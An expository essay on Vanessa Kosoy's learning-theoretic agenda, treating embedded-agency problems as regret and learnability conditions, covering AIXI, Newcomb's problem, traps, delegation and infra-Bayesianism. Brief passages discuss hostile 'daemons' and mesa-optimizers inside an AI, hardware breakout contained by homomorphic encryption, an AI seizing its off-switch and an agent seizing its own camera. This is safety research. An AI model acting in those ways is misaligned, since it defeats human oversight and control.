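# How the learning-theoretic agenda restates the problems of embedded agency as conditions on regret and learnability

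## Background: embedded agents, Newcomb's problem and regret

An embedded agent is part of the environment it models and acts on, and is smaller than that environment. People and warehouse robots are examples. Most mathematical theories of rational choice instead describe an agent that stands outside its world, receives observations from it and sends actions back. In 2018, Demski and Garrabrant published a list of the problems that arise without this separation, later collected in *Embedded Agency* (2019). Vanessa Kosoy began the learning-theoretic agenda the same year, aiming to develop a mathematical theory of agents in the language of learning theory. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023) updates that programme.

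### The agent outside its world

In the standard picture, an agent and an environment take turns. The agent sends an action, and the environment returns a percept (an observation together with a reward). A policy is a rule that maps the history so far to the next action, or to probabilities over actions. An environment maps the history and the latest action to probabilities over the next percept.

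AIXI, a model that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000, is the ideal form of such an agent. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, writes it in one line:

$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_k r_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_m r_m}\,[r_k+\cdots+r_m]\sum_{q:\,U(q,a_1..a_m)=o_1r_1..o_mr_m}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The formula is easiest to read from the right. Each $q$ is a program for a universal computer $U$ and represents one possible environment. The last sum runs over all programs that would produce a given string of observations $o$ and rewards $r$ in response to the actions $a$. Each program has weight $2^{-\ell(q)}$, where $\ell(q)$ is its length in bits, so a 10-bit program weighs about one thousandth and a 20-bit program about one millionth. These weights are AIXI's prior, the probabilities it gives to its hypotheses before it has seen anything. As observations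 and rewards come in, programs that would have produced different ones drop out. AIXI plans ahead to the last step $m$ using the alternating maxima and sums on the left, which pick the best of its possible actions and average over the observations and rewards that might follow.

AIXI is therefore Bayesian reinforcement learning (learning to act from rewards, with probabilities over hypotheses) plus a preference for simple worlds. Hutter reports a proof that no other agent does at least as well in every environment and better in some. In the long run, a variant earns as much as an agent that knew its environment from the start, when the environments make this possible. Nobody can run AIXI because it is only limit-computable, which means a program can print guesses that eventually settle on the right action, but there is no way to tell when they have settled. Approximations can be run, and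 by 2012 one had learned tic-tac-toe, a small form of poker and Pacman without being told the rules.

Demski and Garrabrant accept that AIXI is impossible to run, since an idealization can still explain things, but they object that it does well by being much bigger than anything it has to learn about. AIXI's hypotheses cover only computable environments, and AIXI itself is not computable, so none of them describes a world that contains an AIXI. If two AIXIs play a game against each other, neither has the other among its hypotheses.

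### The embedded agency list

The survey contrasts Alexei, who plays a video game from his chair, with Emmy, who lives inside hers. Emmy has no clean input and output channels, is smaller than her world, can reason about and improve herself, and is made of the same stuff as everything around her. Demski and Garrabrant derive four problem areas from these differences and warn that the areas overlap.

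Decision theory is about choosing when there is no function from actions to outcomes to maximize. The basic problem is counterfactuals. An agent that knows it will take a ten-dollar bill gives probability zero to taking the five-dollar bill beside it, so ordinary conditional probability gives 0/0 as the expected payoff of taking the five. Logical counterfactuals are worse, because the alternative contradicts something the agent can prove. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that searches for proofs before it acts, proves that taking the ten would yield nothing, and takes the five. The proof is valid because the agent does not take the ten, and a false premise implies anything. Newcomblike reasoning concerns worlds that contain copies or good predictors of the agent. Decision theory also covers reasoning about other agents generally, extortion (what to do about agents who threaten because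 they expect threats to work) and coordination. Logical updatelessness is the problem of choosing a policy in advance, while the agent is still ignorant of much that follows logically from what it knows.

The survey's discussion of embedded world-models includes realizability, the assumption that the true world is among the agent's hypotheses. A small agent in a large world cannot rely on this assumption. Logical uncertainty is about assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that one has neither proved nor refuted. High-level models describe the world in terms of tables and chairs, and multi-level models have to connect the tables to the atoms. An ontological crisis occurs when an agent adopts a better model of the world that no longer contains the things its goals refer to. Naturalized induction means learning a world-model that includes the learner. Anthropic reasoning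 is about what an observer should conclude when several copies of that observer may exist.

Robust delegation concerns an agent that hands its goals to something more capable, which may be its own future self. Vingean reflection means trusting such a successor without being able to predict what it will do. The tiling problem requires an agent to be able to approve successors that reason as it does, which must in turn be able to approve successors of the same kind. Goodhart's law is the tendency of a measure to stop tracking the goal once someone optimizes the measure. Value loading is the task of giving the successor goals that the first agent cannot write out in full. Corrigibility is the successor's willingness to let others modify it, and informed oversight is the supervision of a system that knows more than its supervisor.

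Subsystem alignment is the same worry about an agent's own parts. A search through a rich enough space of programs may find one that is itself an optimizer with its own objective. The survey calls such a program a mesa-optimizer and gives the example of humans, which natural selection produced. Benign induction and benign optimization would be ways of predicting and searching that never produce a hostile part, and transparency would let people inspect the parts to check.

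### Regret and learnable classes

In learning theory, researchers prove how well an algorithm does when it starts out ignorant. The usual measure for agents is regret, which is the expected reward an agent would get if it knew its environment, minus the expected reward it actually gets. *An Introduction to Reinforcement Learning for Understanding Infra-Bayesianism*, a 2025 tutorial for newcomers to the theory that grew out of Kosoy's agenda, explains regret using the example of a bird that steps on levers to get seeds.

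The bird has two levers. The left one drops a seed 60% of the time and the right one 40%, but the bird doesn't know these odds. A bird that knew them would step on the left lever every time and collect about 600 seeds in 1,000 steps.

A hungry bird tries each lever once and stays with whichever gave a seed, picking at random after a tie. It ends up on Right with probability 0.4, because there is a 0.16 chance that only Right gave a seed, plus half of the 0.48 chance of a tie. On Right it loses an average of 0.2 seeds per step, so its expected regret is about 0.08 seeds per step however long it lives. A patient bird with $n$ steps left tries each lever $n^{2/3}$ times, then settles on the one that gave more seeds. For 1,000 steps that means 100 tries of each. It loses 20 seeds on average while trying Right, but then settles on the wrong lever only about once in 500 lives.

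| Steps | Hungry bird, total regret | Per step | Patient bird, total regret | Per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 80 | 0.08 | 20 | 0.02 |
| 1,000,000 | 80,000 | 0.08 | 2,000 | 0.002 |
| 1,000,000,000 | 80,000,000 | 0.08 | 200,000 | 0.0002 |

The hungry bird's regret grows linearly with time. The patient bird's regret grows sublinearly for any pair of levers, so its average regret per step goes to zero.

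For agents with no fixed lifespan, theorists discount the future instead. A reward $t$ steps ahead counts $\gamma^t$, with $\gamma$ a little below 1; at $\gamma = 0.999$ the agent in effect cares about the next thousand steps or so. For a policy $\pi$ in an environment $\mu$, with rewards $r_t$ between 0 and 1:

$$V_\gamma(\pi,\mu)=(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t r_t\Big],\qquad \mathrm{Reg}_\gamma(\pi,\mu)=\max_{\pi'}V_\gamma(\pi',\mu)-V_\gamma(\pi,\mu)$$

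The factor $1-\gamma$ turns the total into an average. A hypothesis class is the set of possible environments an agent considers. The class is learnable if there is a family of policies $\pi_\gamma$, one for each discount, such that $\mathrm{Reg}_\gamma(\pi_\gamma,\mu)$ goes to zero as $\gamma$ goes to 1 for every $\mu$ in the class. The same family must work for every environment in the class, because the agent doesn't know which one it is in. A bandit is an environment, like the levers, in which the percept depends only on the current action. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* proves that a class of bandits is always learnable.

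Some very small classes are not learnable. Suppose a class contains two environments. In the first, going left at the first step brings reward 1 forever and going right brings 0 forever. In the second, these rewards are swapped. A policy that goes left with probability $p$ has regret $1-p$ in the first and $p$ in the second. The two regrets add up to 1 at every discount, so at least one of them is always 1/2 or more. The wrong first move is a trap, an action whose long-run harm cannot be undone, as with death. *Performance guarantees* acknowledges that neither the classical theory nor Kosoy's extension of it explains well how to act when there may be traps.

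A Bayesian agent in this framework has a prior over the class of environments. Its Bayesian regret is the average of its regrets over the class, weighted by the prior, and a Bayes-optimal policy minimizes that average. If a countable class is learnable and the prior gives every member nonzero weight, then Bayes-optimal policies learn the class. This is because the family of policies that learns the class has Bayesian regret going to zero, and Bayes-optimal policies do at least as well. Regret in each environment must then also go to zero, since it is at most the Bayesian regret divided by that environment's prior weight. For example, if an environment has prior weight 0.01 and the Bayesian regret is 0.0001, regret in that environment is at most 0.01.

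### When the truth lies outside the class

All this assumes realizability, meaning that the true environment is in the class and has some prior probability, however small. Game theorists say that such a prior has a grain of truth. A theorem of David Blackwell and Lester Dubins then guarantees that, with probability 1, the agent's predictions about what it will see under its own policy converge to the truth. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, point out that the theorem holds even when the environment keeps changing, for instance because it contains other agents that are learning.

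*What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* uses a coin to show what happens when realizability fails. A learner believes that the coin has some fixed bias and starts with all biases equally likely. After $h$ heads in $n$ flips, it gives the next head probability $(h+1)/(n+2)$. If heads and tails alternate, the estimate settles at 1/2, which misses the pattern but is the best fixed bias for the sequence. If the runs instead double in length (1 head, 2 tails, 4 heads, 8 tails and so on), the estimate never settles, even as the learner grows more confident. After 7 flips the learner puts heads at 6/9, or 0.67, and eight tails follow. After 15 flips it puts heads at 6/17, or 0.35, and sixteen heads follow. After 127 flips its estimate of the bias is 0.67 with a standard deviation of 0.04, and 128 tails later it is 0.33 with a standard deviation of 0.03. If the learner always bets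 on the side it thinks likelier, it keeps losing about one flip in three. Someone who knew the pattern would lose none, so the regret is linear.

Bayesian updating still has one guarantee when no hypothesis is true. Demski and Garrabrant note that its cumulative logarithmic loss, a standard score for probability forecasts, exceeds that of any hypothesis by at most the logarithm of one over that hypothesis's prior weight. Its predictions are therefore nearly as good as those of the best coin in the class, but even that coin gives poor predictions. The guarantee also covers only predictions, not the actions an agent must take.

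*What is Inadequate about Bayesianism* also gives an example involving action. Omega, a skilled predictor, has two yes-or-no questions, each equally likely to have either answer, and puts one of them to Bob. Bob may decline, or may bet on an answer, winning 1.10 dollars if right and losing 1 dollar if wrong. Under every hypothesis Bob considers, Omega's choice of question is independent of Bob's bets, so betting seems to be worth 0.5 × 1.10 − 0.5 × 1, a gain of 5 cents. But Omega predicts Bob's answers and picks a question he will get wrong whenever there is one, which is three times in four. The bet is actually worth 0.25 × 1.10 − 0.75 × 1, a loss of 47.5 cents.

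An agent with low regret on a broad class of environments can still behave badly just outside it. *Performance guarantees* gives an example with two actions, one of which is always worse. A policy plays the worse action as long as the observations run 0, 1, 0, 1, and switches permanently to the better one when the pattern first breaks. In any bandit, the pattern breaks after about two steps on average, so the policy learns the class of bandits. But in an environment where the observations always alternate, it plays the worse action forever.

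### Newcomb's problem

Omega's bets resemble a milder form of a problem that William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. A predictor with an excellent record sets out two boxes. A transparent box holds $1,000. An opaque box holds $1,000,000 if the predictor expected the player to take only that box, and nothing if it expected the player to take both. The predictor fills the boxes before the player chooses.

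| | Predictor foresaw one box | Predictor foresaw both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Player takes the opaque box only | 1,000,000 | 0 |
| Player takes both boxes | 1,001,000 | 1,000 |

Causal decision theory ranks actions by what they cause. The player can no longer change what is in the boxes, so if the player gives probability $q$ to the opaque box being full, taking both boxes is worth $1{,}000{,}000q + 1{,}000$ and taking only the opaque box is worth $1{,}000{,}000q$. The causal theorist therefore takes both, whatever $q$ is. Evidential decision theory ranks actions by how good the news of having taken them would be. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, it values taking one box at 990,000 dollars and taking both at 11,000, and it favors one box as long as the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time. The evidential theorist points out that one-boxers leave rich. The causal theorist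 answers that the predictor has chosen to reward a bad way of choosing, and that each one-boxer would have left with 1,000 dollars more by taking both boxes.

Updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, recommends following the policy that one's earlier self would have committed to before seeing anything. It also takes one box, but a card game in Demski and Garrabrant's survey shows how it differs from evidential decision theory. Alice draws a high or a low card with equal chance and may reveal it. Bob then states his probability $p$ that the card is high, and Alice loses $p^2$ dollars. If Alice sees a low card, revealing it costs her nothing, so both the causal and the evidential theorist would reveal it. But if Alice reveals low cards, an unrevealed card must be high, so she loses a dollar every time she draws a high card, for an average loss of 50 cents. Never revealing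 costs 25 cents whichever card she draws, so an updateless Alice never reveals. Demski and Garrabrant acknowledge that the earlier self has to foresee every situation that could arise, and an embedded agent's earlier self is too small to do that.

Newcomb's problem also fails to fit the learning-theory definitions above, in which an environment determines the next percept from the history and the action. If a player whose policy is to take one box slips and takes both, the payoff is 1,001,000. A player whose policy is to take both boxes performs the same action and gets 1,000. Because the percept depends on the policy, no standard environment describes the game, and regret is undefined for it until the definition changes. Experimenting does not help much either, since a player who occasionally tries two-boxing at random learns that two-boxing pays more.

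### Naturalized induction

Predictors are awkward because they contain a model of the agent, and a physical world goes further by containing the agent itself. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, a forerunner of the 2018 list, start from the induction problem that Ray Solomonoff posed in 1964. In that problem, an agent receives one bit at a time from an environment and must guess the next. The possible environments are all computer programs, with simpler ones given more weight, and the agent is scored on its accuracy. Naturalized induction is the same problem for an agent that its environment computes. It requires new answers to which environments contain the agent, what makes one of them simpler than another, and how to score the agent.

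Suppose a warehouse robot runs AIXI on a computer that sits under a heavy shelf. Its hypotheses are programs that return a camera image for every sequence of motor commands. Hutter's formula counts only programs that keep returning percepts up to step $m$, so none of them can represent the shelf falling, crushing the computer and ending the stream of images before then. The closest hypothesis is one in which AIXI keeps receiving images, but they are all black.

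A physicist's description of the warehouse has the opposite defect. It includes the chip, the shelf and what happens when they meet, but it doesn't identify which atoms are the robot, and it treats the motor commands as more physics, with no place for a choice. To predict the next image from such a description, the robot needs a further rule connecting the two, which Demski and Garrabrant, following Rob Bensinger, call a bridging hypothesis. They doubt that this is the right structure, and remark that it is certainly not how we imagine babies learning.

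Goals raise a similar difficulty. Soares and Fallenstein want to score an agent by what happens in the world, because an agent that cares only about its observations has a reason to take control of its camera. But if the goal is to have more diamond in the warehouse, someone has to identify diamond in the world-model, and a model based on quantum physics may contain nothing that corresponds to the atoms used to define the goal.

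Meulemans and colleagues partly address this problem. Their agents predict their own actions along with their percepts, so each hypothesis describes a whole universe, including the agent's behaviour. In the prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy, such an agent can treat its own cooperation as evidence that the copy will cooperate, and so choose to cooperate. Formally, though, each universe is still a probability distribution over sequences of the agent's actions and percepts, so the shelf and the chip enter it only through what the camera shows.

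## 2018: the learning-theoretic agenda and its own list of problems

Kosoy's agenda is a few months older than the embedded agency list. It won the $7,500 first prize in the third round of the AI Alignment Prize, a contest for research on making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend. Mowshowitz and Slepnev, who ran the contest, took entries for that round from April 15 to June 30, 2018. BlueDot Impact's link to the first *Embedded Agency* post contains the date October 29, 2018, and Mowshowitz and Slepnev's *Announcement* lists the series among the winners of the following round. So Kosoy did not take her problems from the published list.

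The two lists have a common background. Kosoy was a research associate at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies AI safety, according to *Tel Aviv* (2018), a July notice for one of her lectures. MIRI also hosts *Embedded Agency*, and Soares and Fallenstein wrote their 2014 agenda there. That agenda has chapters on realistic world-models, decision theory, logical uncertainty and Vingean reflection. Kosoy presents her problems as flaws that people had already found in AIXI. Some overlap with Demski and Garrabrant was therefore likely whoever published first, and her method is much more distinctive than her choice of problems.

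### Starting from the guarantee

Steven Byrnes, in *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety*, calls this method "desiderata-first". Kosoy starts with a desideratum, a property precise enough for a proof and chosen so that any algorithm with the property would be safe. She then looks for an algorithm that provably has it, mainly to show that the property is attainable, and is willing to discard the algorithm later. The more common approach is to start with an algorithm that might scale up to human-level ability, such as a deep neural network, and work out how to make it safe.

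The desired guarantee is usually a regret bound, a proven upper limit on regret. Such a bound is relevant to safety if the reward represents what people want. In Byrnes's deliberately silly example, the objective is "don't kill anyone", and an algorithm that provably scores well on it will not kill many people.

Kosoy insists on proof because humanity may get only one attempt at building a very capable AI, which would leave little experimental evidence. Without a theory, it is also hard to know whether findings about weak systems carry over to strong ones. She wants every mathematical assumption to be either proved or as well supported as the main conjectures of complexity theory. She allows heuristics if the worst they can do is leave the AI weak.

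She plans to start by asking what an agent could learn from its observations, ignoring limits on computation. She would then look for "weakly feasible" algorithms, whose running time may grow exponentially with the length of the correct hypothesis in bits, and finally for "strongly feasible" ones, which stay fast over the whole hypothesis class. When she wrote, theorists could prove guarantees for strongly feasible algorithms only in narrow settings, such as environments with few states.

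All this assumes that intelligence has a compact description. Kosoy doesn't expect a tractable theory of Rococo architecture, but she thinks intelligence is a natural concept, like those of physics. She argues that a simple algorithm might produce it because humans evolved in one kind of environment and then landed on the Moon, which would be very surprising if the brain were a collection of unrelated tricks for prehistoric life. A commenter suggested a middle position, in which intelligence is a large collection of innovations that each help a little across many tasks. Kosoy found this plausible, but expected only a few of the innovations to matter if one ignores constant and polynomial differences. The Moon landing isn't evidence for one view over the other, since we would also expect it if intelligence were a collection of broadly useful innovations.

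Byrnes raises a different objection, to Kosoy's hope of excluding many dangers indirectly. An AI that seized control of its own off-switch, for example, would score badly on a good objective, so proving that the AI scores well would also prove that it leaves the switch alone. Byrnes expects powerful systems to plan how to improve their own models of the world, and thinks that for such systems one would have to rule out the dangerous behavior before one could hope to prove the regret bound. Kosoy replies that she makes no strong claims about what goes on inside the algorithm. She treats low Bayesian regret as a standard the algorithm should meet, and Q-learning, a simple method that learns the value of each action from experience, provably meets it. She adds that little can be proved when a deep neural network does the learning. Byrnes's objection therefore still applies to the systems people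 actually build, for which no proof excluding the danger exists yet.

### Four flaws in AIXI

Kosoy lists four reasons AIXI, the obvious candidate for a mathematical definition of intelligence, falls short: traps, Cartesian duality, irreflexivity and decision-theoretic paradoxes.

AIXI has no interesting regret bound because of traps: its hypotheses include unlearnable pairs, such as the two environments with the rewards for left and right swapped. By Kosoy's definition, the heat death of the universe is not a trap if the agent cannot avoid it. At a fixed discount, traps are a matter of degree, and the word applies to actions that lose a substantial fraction of the value. Demski and Garrabrant's survey has no separate heading for traps.

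Cartesian duality is the assumption that the environment cannot affect the algorithm the agent runs. In reality, someone could break into a robot's computer and change its software. Kosoy proposes treating any event that destroys or alters the agent as another kind of trap. The event moves the environment into a terminal state, which it never leaves, and the reward there equals the value of the universe carrying on without the agent. In the example of the warehouse robot under the heavy shelf, AIXI can only predict black camera images, but Kosoy's robot can have a hypothesis with a "crushed" state, worth perhaps 0.2 per step because other robots will go on working. The robot goes around the shelf if doing so is worth 0.7.

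She also suggests treating self-modification as a terminal state, because the agent that chose it no longer exists afterwards. Elsewhere in the agenda, she describes self-modification as a game whose players are all the possible modified versions of the agent. The state of the world includes which version is in control. If modifications that change the agent's goals count as traps, the remaining players share the same goals, and a theorem about cooperative games would also apply to self-modification.

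Kosoy points out that an agent cannot learn about terminal states by trying them, because reaching one ends its observations. The proposal also keeps much of the Cartesian picture. It treats being crushed as one more state of an environment that otherwise takes in actions and returns percepts, and the robot's observations cannot determine the value of the world after its death. The robot still lacks a model of itself as a machine made of the same material as the shelf, which naturalized induction requires.

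Kosoy uses "irreflexivity" to mean that AIXI's hypotheses do not include AIXI itself. A smaller agent has the same problem because its prior can contain only hypotheses simpler than the agent, while the universe containing it is more complex. This is nearly the problem that Demski and Garrabrant call realizability. Kosoy thinks solving it requires going beyond Bayesianism, and she treats it as the key to many of the other problems on her list.

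The decision-theoretic paradoxes arise because AIXI resembles a causal decision theorist and so apparently takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Kosoy considers this less clear-cut, because philosophers usually give the agent a finished model of the situation, whereas a learning agent has to acquire one. If the game repeats, AIXI learns from experience that taking one box earns more. Other versions of the problem contain a predictor that the agent cannot simulate, so they require a solution to irreflexivity first. Decision theory is one of the four main topics in Demski and Garrabrant's survey, but Kosoy's working hypothesis in 2018 was that it would be "mostly solved (or dissolved)" by dealing with irreflexivity, learning values from people, and allowing for self-modification.

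Kosoy's central claim is that repairing all four flaws should produce a single optimality condition, a regret bound, that could serve as a rigorous definition of intelligence. Informally, intelligence is the ability to make choices that promote one's goals in an environment one does not fully know, and a regret bound over a broad enough class of environments makes this exact. It might also lead to a definition of values, since having certain values would mean being intelligent with respect to them. She thought this definition would probably have to be looser for people, who are only imperfectly rational. The regret bound also gives a test of when the work on Kosoy's list is done, but nobody has specified the class of environments the test depends on. The class of all computable environments is too broad because some contain traps, and a class that is too narrow would let a thermostat count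 as intelligent.

Kosoy also relies heavily on the regret bound in the parts of the agenda that correspond to robust delegation and subsystem alignment. She uses the word "daemons" for intelligent agents with hostile aims that an AI ends up simulating in its own reasoning, which are similar to the mesa-optimizers in the embedded agency list. Some daemons would act through the AI's ordinary outputs. For example, a distant superintelligence might simulate the AI's situation so closely that the AI cannot tell whether it is on Earth, then make the simulation diverge at a crucial moment so that the AI does harm. Kosoy expects a good enough regret bound to exclude this, though she warns that the attack might still succeed if the false hypothesis were overwhelmingly more likely than the true one. Other daemons might break out through the hardware. She suggests guarding against those by running the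 AI under homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer work on data without decrypting it, but this would slow the AI down a great deal.

### Incomplete models

To deal with irreflexivity, Kosoy uses hypotheses that describe only part of the world. An ordinary hypothesis is a single environment, which assigns a probability to everything the agent might see. An incomplete model $\Phi$ is a nonempty convex set of environments, where convex means that any random mixture of two members is also a member. The agent judges a policy by how it does in the worst environment in the set, so the policy's value is a guarantee that holds for every member. If $\mathcal{H}$ is a collection of incomplete models, Kosoy calls it learnable when there are policies $\pi^*_\gamma$, one for each discount, such that for every $\Phi$ in $\mathcal{H}$

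$$\lim_{\gamma\to 1}\Big(\max_{\pi}\min_{\mu\in\Phi}V_\gamma(\pi,\mu)-\min_{\mu\in\Phi}V_\gamma(\pi^*_\gamma,\mu)\Big)=0$$

The first term is the best guarantee for an agent that knows $\Phi$ from the start. The second is the guarantee for an agent that has to learn which $\Phi$ applies. If every $\Phi$ contains only one environment, the two minima disappear and this becomes the ordinary definition of a learnable class.

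Suppose the bird with two levers considers two incomplete models. In the first, the left lever drops a seed with probability at least 0.6 at every step, whatever has happened before, and the right lever may do anything. In the second, the levers swap roles. The bird doesn't need to model whatever controls the unpredictable lever, which could be a machine far more complex than the bird. Under the first model, the bird can guarantee at most 0.6 seeds per step on average, which it does by always stepping on the left lever.

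The patient bird, which tries each lever 100 times and then settles on the better one, does badly if the right lever gives a seed 90% of the time during the trials and never again. It collects about 150 seeds in 1,000 steps, when it could have had 600. A bird can avoid this by choosing at random at every step, with odds that keep shifting toward the lever that has done better. Learning theorists have algorithms of this type for games in which an opponent sets the payoffs, and these algorithms get close to 0.6 seeds per step under either model. The condition guarantees no more than that. If the right lever gives a seed 90% of the time forever, a bird that stays on the left lever and gets 0.6 seeds per step still meets the standard for the first model.

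An incomplete model can also represent a world with too many states to describe. Kosoy suggests dividing the states into a finite number of cells and letting an imagined opponent choose the exact state within the cell after every move. The warehouse robot could track its position to the nearest square meter and plan for the least favorable spot inside each square, so that a plan that works for those spots also works in the real warehouse.

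The agent can have a prior over incomplete models, much as a Bayesian has a prior over environments. The opponent picks the worst environment from each model separately, so the agent chooses the policy that maximizes the prior-weighted average of the utility guaranteed under each model. The earlier argument about Bayes-optimal policies also shows that this policy learns any learnable countable collection of incomplete models, provided the prior gives every model in it nonzero weight.

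Kosoy goes one step further and lets environments belong to a model to a degree. A fuzzy model gives each environment $\mu$ a membership $\phi(\mu)$ between 0 and 1, with at least one full member, and the value of a policy $\pi$ is

$$\min_{\mu}\big(V_\gamma(\pi,\mu)+1-\phi(\mu)\big)$$

An environment with low membership gets a large bonus and so is rarely the worst case. Suppose each environment's membership is the value that some fixed policy $\pi_0$ earns there, and that $\pi_0$ earns the full value of 1 in at least one environment. Under this model $\pi_0$ scores exactly 1, the highest possible score. A policy that comes within 0.01 of that score must satisfy $V_\gamma(\pi,\mu)\ge V_\gamma(\pi_0,\mu)-0.01$ in every environment. An agent that learns this model therefore learns to do about as well as $\pi_0$ everywhere, even where it has no accurate picture of its environment.

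Kosoy had already proved a result of this kind for agents that only make predictions. The theorem, in *Minimax forecasting*, establishes asymptotic optimality whenever the environment fits one of the incomplete models in the agent's prior. The 2018 agenda extends the definitions to agents that act, but leaves regret bounds for particular classes to future work. It also proposes tests, including whether agents that reason this way reach sensible outcomes in games against each other. Kosoy expected them to reach a Nash equilibrium (a state in which no player gains by changing strategy alone) in zero-sum games, and did not know what would happen in other games.

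### Traps, and the choice between Heaven and Hell

Incomplete models do not solve the problem of traps. A single environment is itself a convex set, so two environments that ordinary learning cannot handle together are still unlearnable as a pair. Kosoy's main tool here is delegation, in which the AI can pass its turn to a human advisor who has the same actions available. Byrnes explains that this assumes the advisor avoids traps and at least sometimes takes the best action. The AI takes only actions that it is fairly confident the human could take in the same situation, and it delegates less as it learns. Kosoy proved a regret bound for this arrangement that holds even in environments with traps.

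In the comments on the agenda, the researcher Jessica Taylor questioned whether an advisor who acts sensibly alone would still do so after the AI had started something the advisor did not understand, such as building a nuclear reactor. Kosoy answered that the advisor could keep a written diary of reasoning, which the AI would have to continue. The advisor would not build a reactor without first reading an explanation of reactors, so the AI would not either. Taylor thought this amounted to requiring transparency. Kosoy agreed that it could be called that, but saw an advantage in getting transparency from the learning setup instead of building it in by hand. Kosoy added the diary to the agenda and credited the discussion with Taylor.

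Delegation also passes the difficulty on to the advisor. Children learn about dangers from their parents and inherit some knowledge of them through their DNA, but humanity as a whole has had no advisor. Kosoy tentatively suggested that humans live in a fairly forgiving environment, where one person or a small group can rarely ruin things for everybody, so each life works like one round of an experiment. Taylor replied that people avoid traps by thinking, and cited nuclear deterrence and the phasing out of CFCs, the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Kosoy said that by learning she meant any way of doing well in an initially unknown environment, including thinking. She noted that governments acted on CFCs only after some of the damage was visible.

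Kosoy then gave a simple example of the problem. A panel has two buttons, one leading to Heaven and the other to Hell. The player can only find out which is which by pressing one, and goes to Hell after a minute without pressing either. No learnable class can contain both versions of the panel. Kosoy asked what reasonable assumption could exclude one version, or both if the two are to be treated alike. Taylor did not want to exclude either and recommended giving up asymptotic optimality. Instead, Taylor argued, an agent should have a fixed prior and maximize expected utility, as AIXI does, without a guarantee of doing well across a broad class of environments. Taylor thought asymptotic optimality suited limited problems but could not apply to steering a civilization.

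Taylor is right about the panel itself. An agent that gives a 60% chance to the left button being Heaven should press it, and that conclusion doesn't require a regret bound. Regret can also differ between cases that the player could not tell apart. If a fair coin inside the environment decides where the buttons lead, there is only one environment, the best policy reaches Heaven half the time, and pressing either button has zero regret. If there are instead two environments, one for each arrangement of the buttons, the same press has a regret of 0 in one and 1 in the other. Kosoy acknowledged this and wrote that whether something is a trap depends on which uncertainty one places in the agent's beliefs and which in the world.

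As a general account of intelligence, Taylor's proposal has a serious weakness, since everything depends on the prior. The discussion of *Curiosity Killed the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, a paper on the dangers of exploring, includes the remark that almost every policy is Bayes-optimal for some universal prior. Kosoy's example is an agent that thinks lifting its left arm might send it to Hell. Suppose that it earns 0.50 per step with the arm down and 0.51 with the arm up, but believes there is a 5% chance that lifting the arm leads to Hell, which is worth 0. Lifting the arm then has an expected value of 0.95 × 0.51, or about 0.48, so the agent never does it. Its policy is Bayes-optimal for its prior, even though it never discovers its mistake, however long it lives.

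Kosoy concluded that an intelligent agent's success in our world should not be a coincidence, and that a definition of intelligence that treats it as a coincidence leaves out part of what intelligence is. She also thought some optimism was rational. Early experimenters with electricity and chemical reactions knew too little physics to be sure they would not destroy the world, but they had few other ways to make progress. The world's survival is weak evidence for optimism, because if an experiment had destroyed it, nobody would be here to observe that.

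Taylor offered an explanation of success that needs no regret bound. Evolution tries many priors and keeps the ones that work, so a surviving animal will have a good prior for this world even if it would fail in most others. This explains the animal's success, but it assumes that a simple prior suited to our universe exists for evolution to find. An agent with unlimited computing power could include all the simple laws of physics among its initial hypotheses, but there is no comparable argument for a small agent. Kosoy's position is stronger here, because a theory of intelligence should explain which features of the world let small agents do well in it.

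Kosoy's own attempt to express this was an assumption that the world can be explored in layers. A weak learner such as evolution rarely falls into traps, and what it learns lets a stronger one, such as humanity, explore the next layer safely. Taylor thought this an interesting line of research but doubted that our world is like that, since most species have died out and nobody can start a nuclear war to test a theory of deterrence. Kosoy replied that people already know enough from earlier layers to avoid such a war without trying it. But she conceded that the assumption applies to the whole prior rather than to any particular environment, and that it may only mean that the prior is learnable.

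## 2020: non-realizability as regret against the worst case of a set

Kosoy's incomplete models defined learning for an agent that can describe only part of its world, but they had no good rule for revising beliefs. In August 2020 she and Alexander Appel, who posts as Diffractor, published infra-Bayesianism, a theory that has such a rule. *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* recounts that the work began as a short summary of her earlier posts. When the details did not work, Kosoy found a more general structure that included the old ideas as special cases, and after five months the result replaced everything she had written about incomplete models. Nearly all the ideas and theorems were Kosoy's, and Appel wrote them up and filled in the proofs.

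The problem was still non-realizability, where the true environment is not among the agent's hypotheses. Kosoy explained the difficulty in terms of computation in an interview with Daniel Filan on his podcast AXRP. An agent can work only with probability distributions that it can compute, and averaging them with a prior gives another distribution of the same kind. A Bayesian agent therefore gives probability one to the world being easy to compute, which is false because the world contains the agent and much else.

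Learning theorists already had results for non-realizable prediction, but few for agents that act. Even for Bayesian prediction, the best result Kosoy and Appel found, by the statistician Cosma Shalizi, requires an ergodic environment, roughly one that settles into stable long-run statistics. Kosoy objects that physical systems settle when they reach thermodynamic equilibrium, and that everything interesting happens before then.

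### Credal sets and the maximin rule

Infra-Bayesianism starts from credal sets, which are closed convex sets of probability distributions. When there are only two outcomes, a credal set is an interval of probabilities. Suppose an urn holds 100 balls, each red or black, in unknown proportions. A Bayesian picks one probability for red, perhaps 1/2, while an agent with a credal set keeps the whole interval [0, 1]. If the agent learns that at most 25 balls are red, the interval shrinks to [0, 1/4]. This is Knightian uncertainty, named after the economist Frank Knight, who wrote about unmeasurable uncertainty in 1921.

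The set has to be convex because an agent with no opinion about which of several distributions is the true one cannot rule out a mixture of them. Suppose the agent learns instead that the urn has either at most 25 red balls or at least 75. Someone may have tossed a coin to choose between an urn with 25 red balls and one with 75, which would make the chance of red 1/2. Other mixtures give every other chance between 1/4 and 3/4, so the set must include those too.

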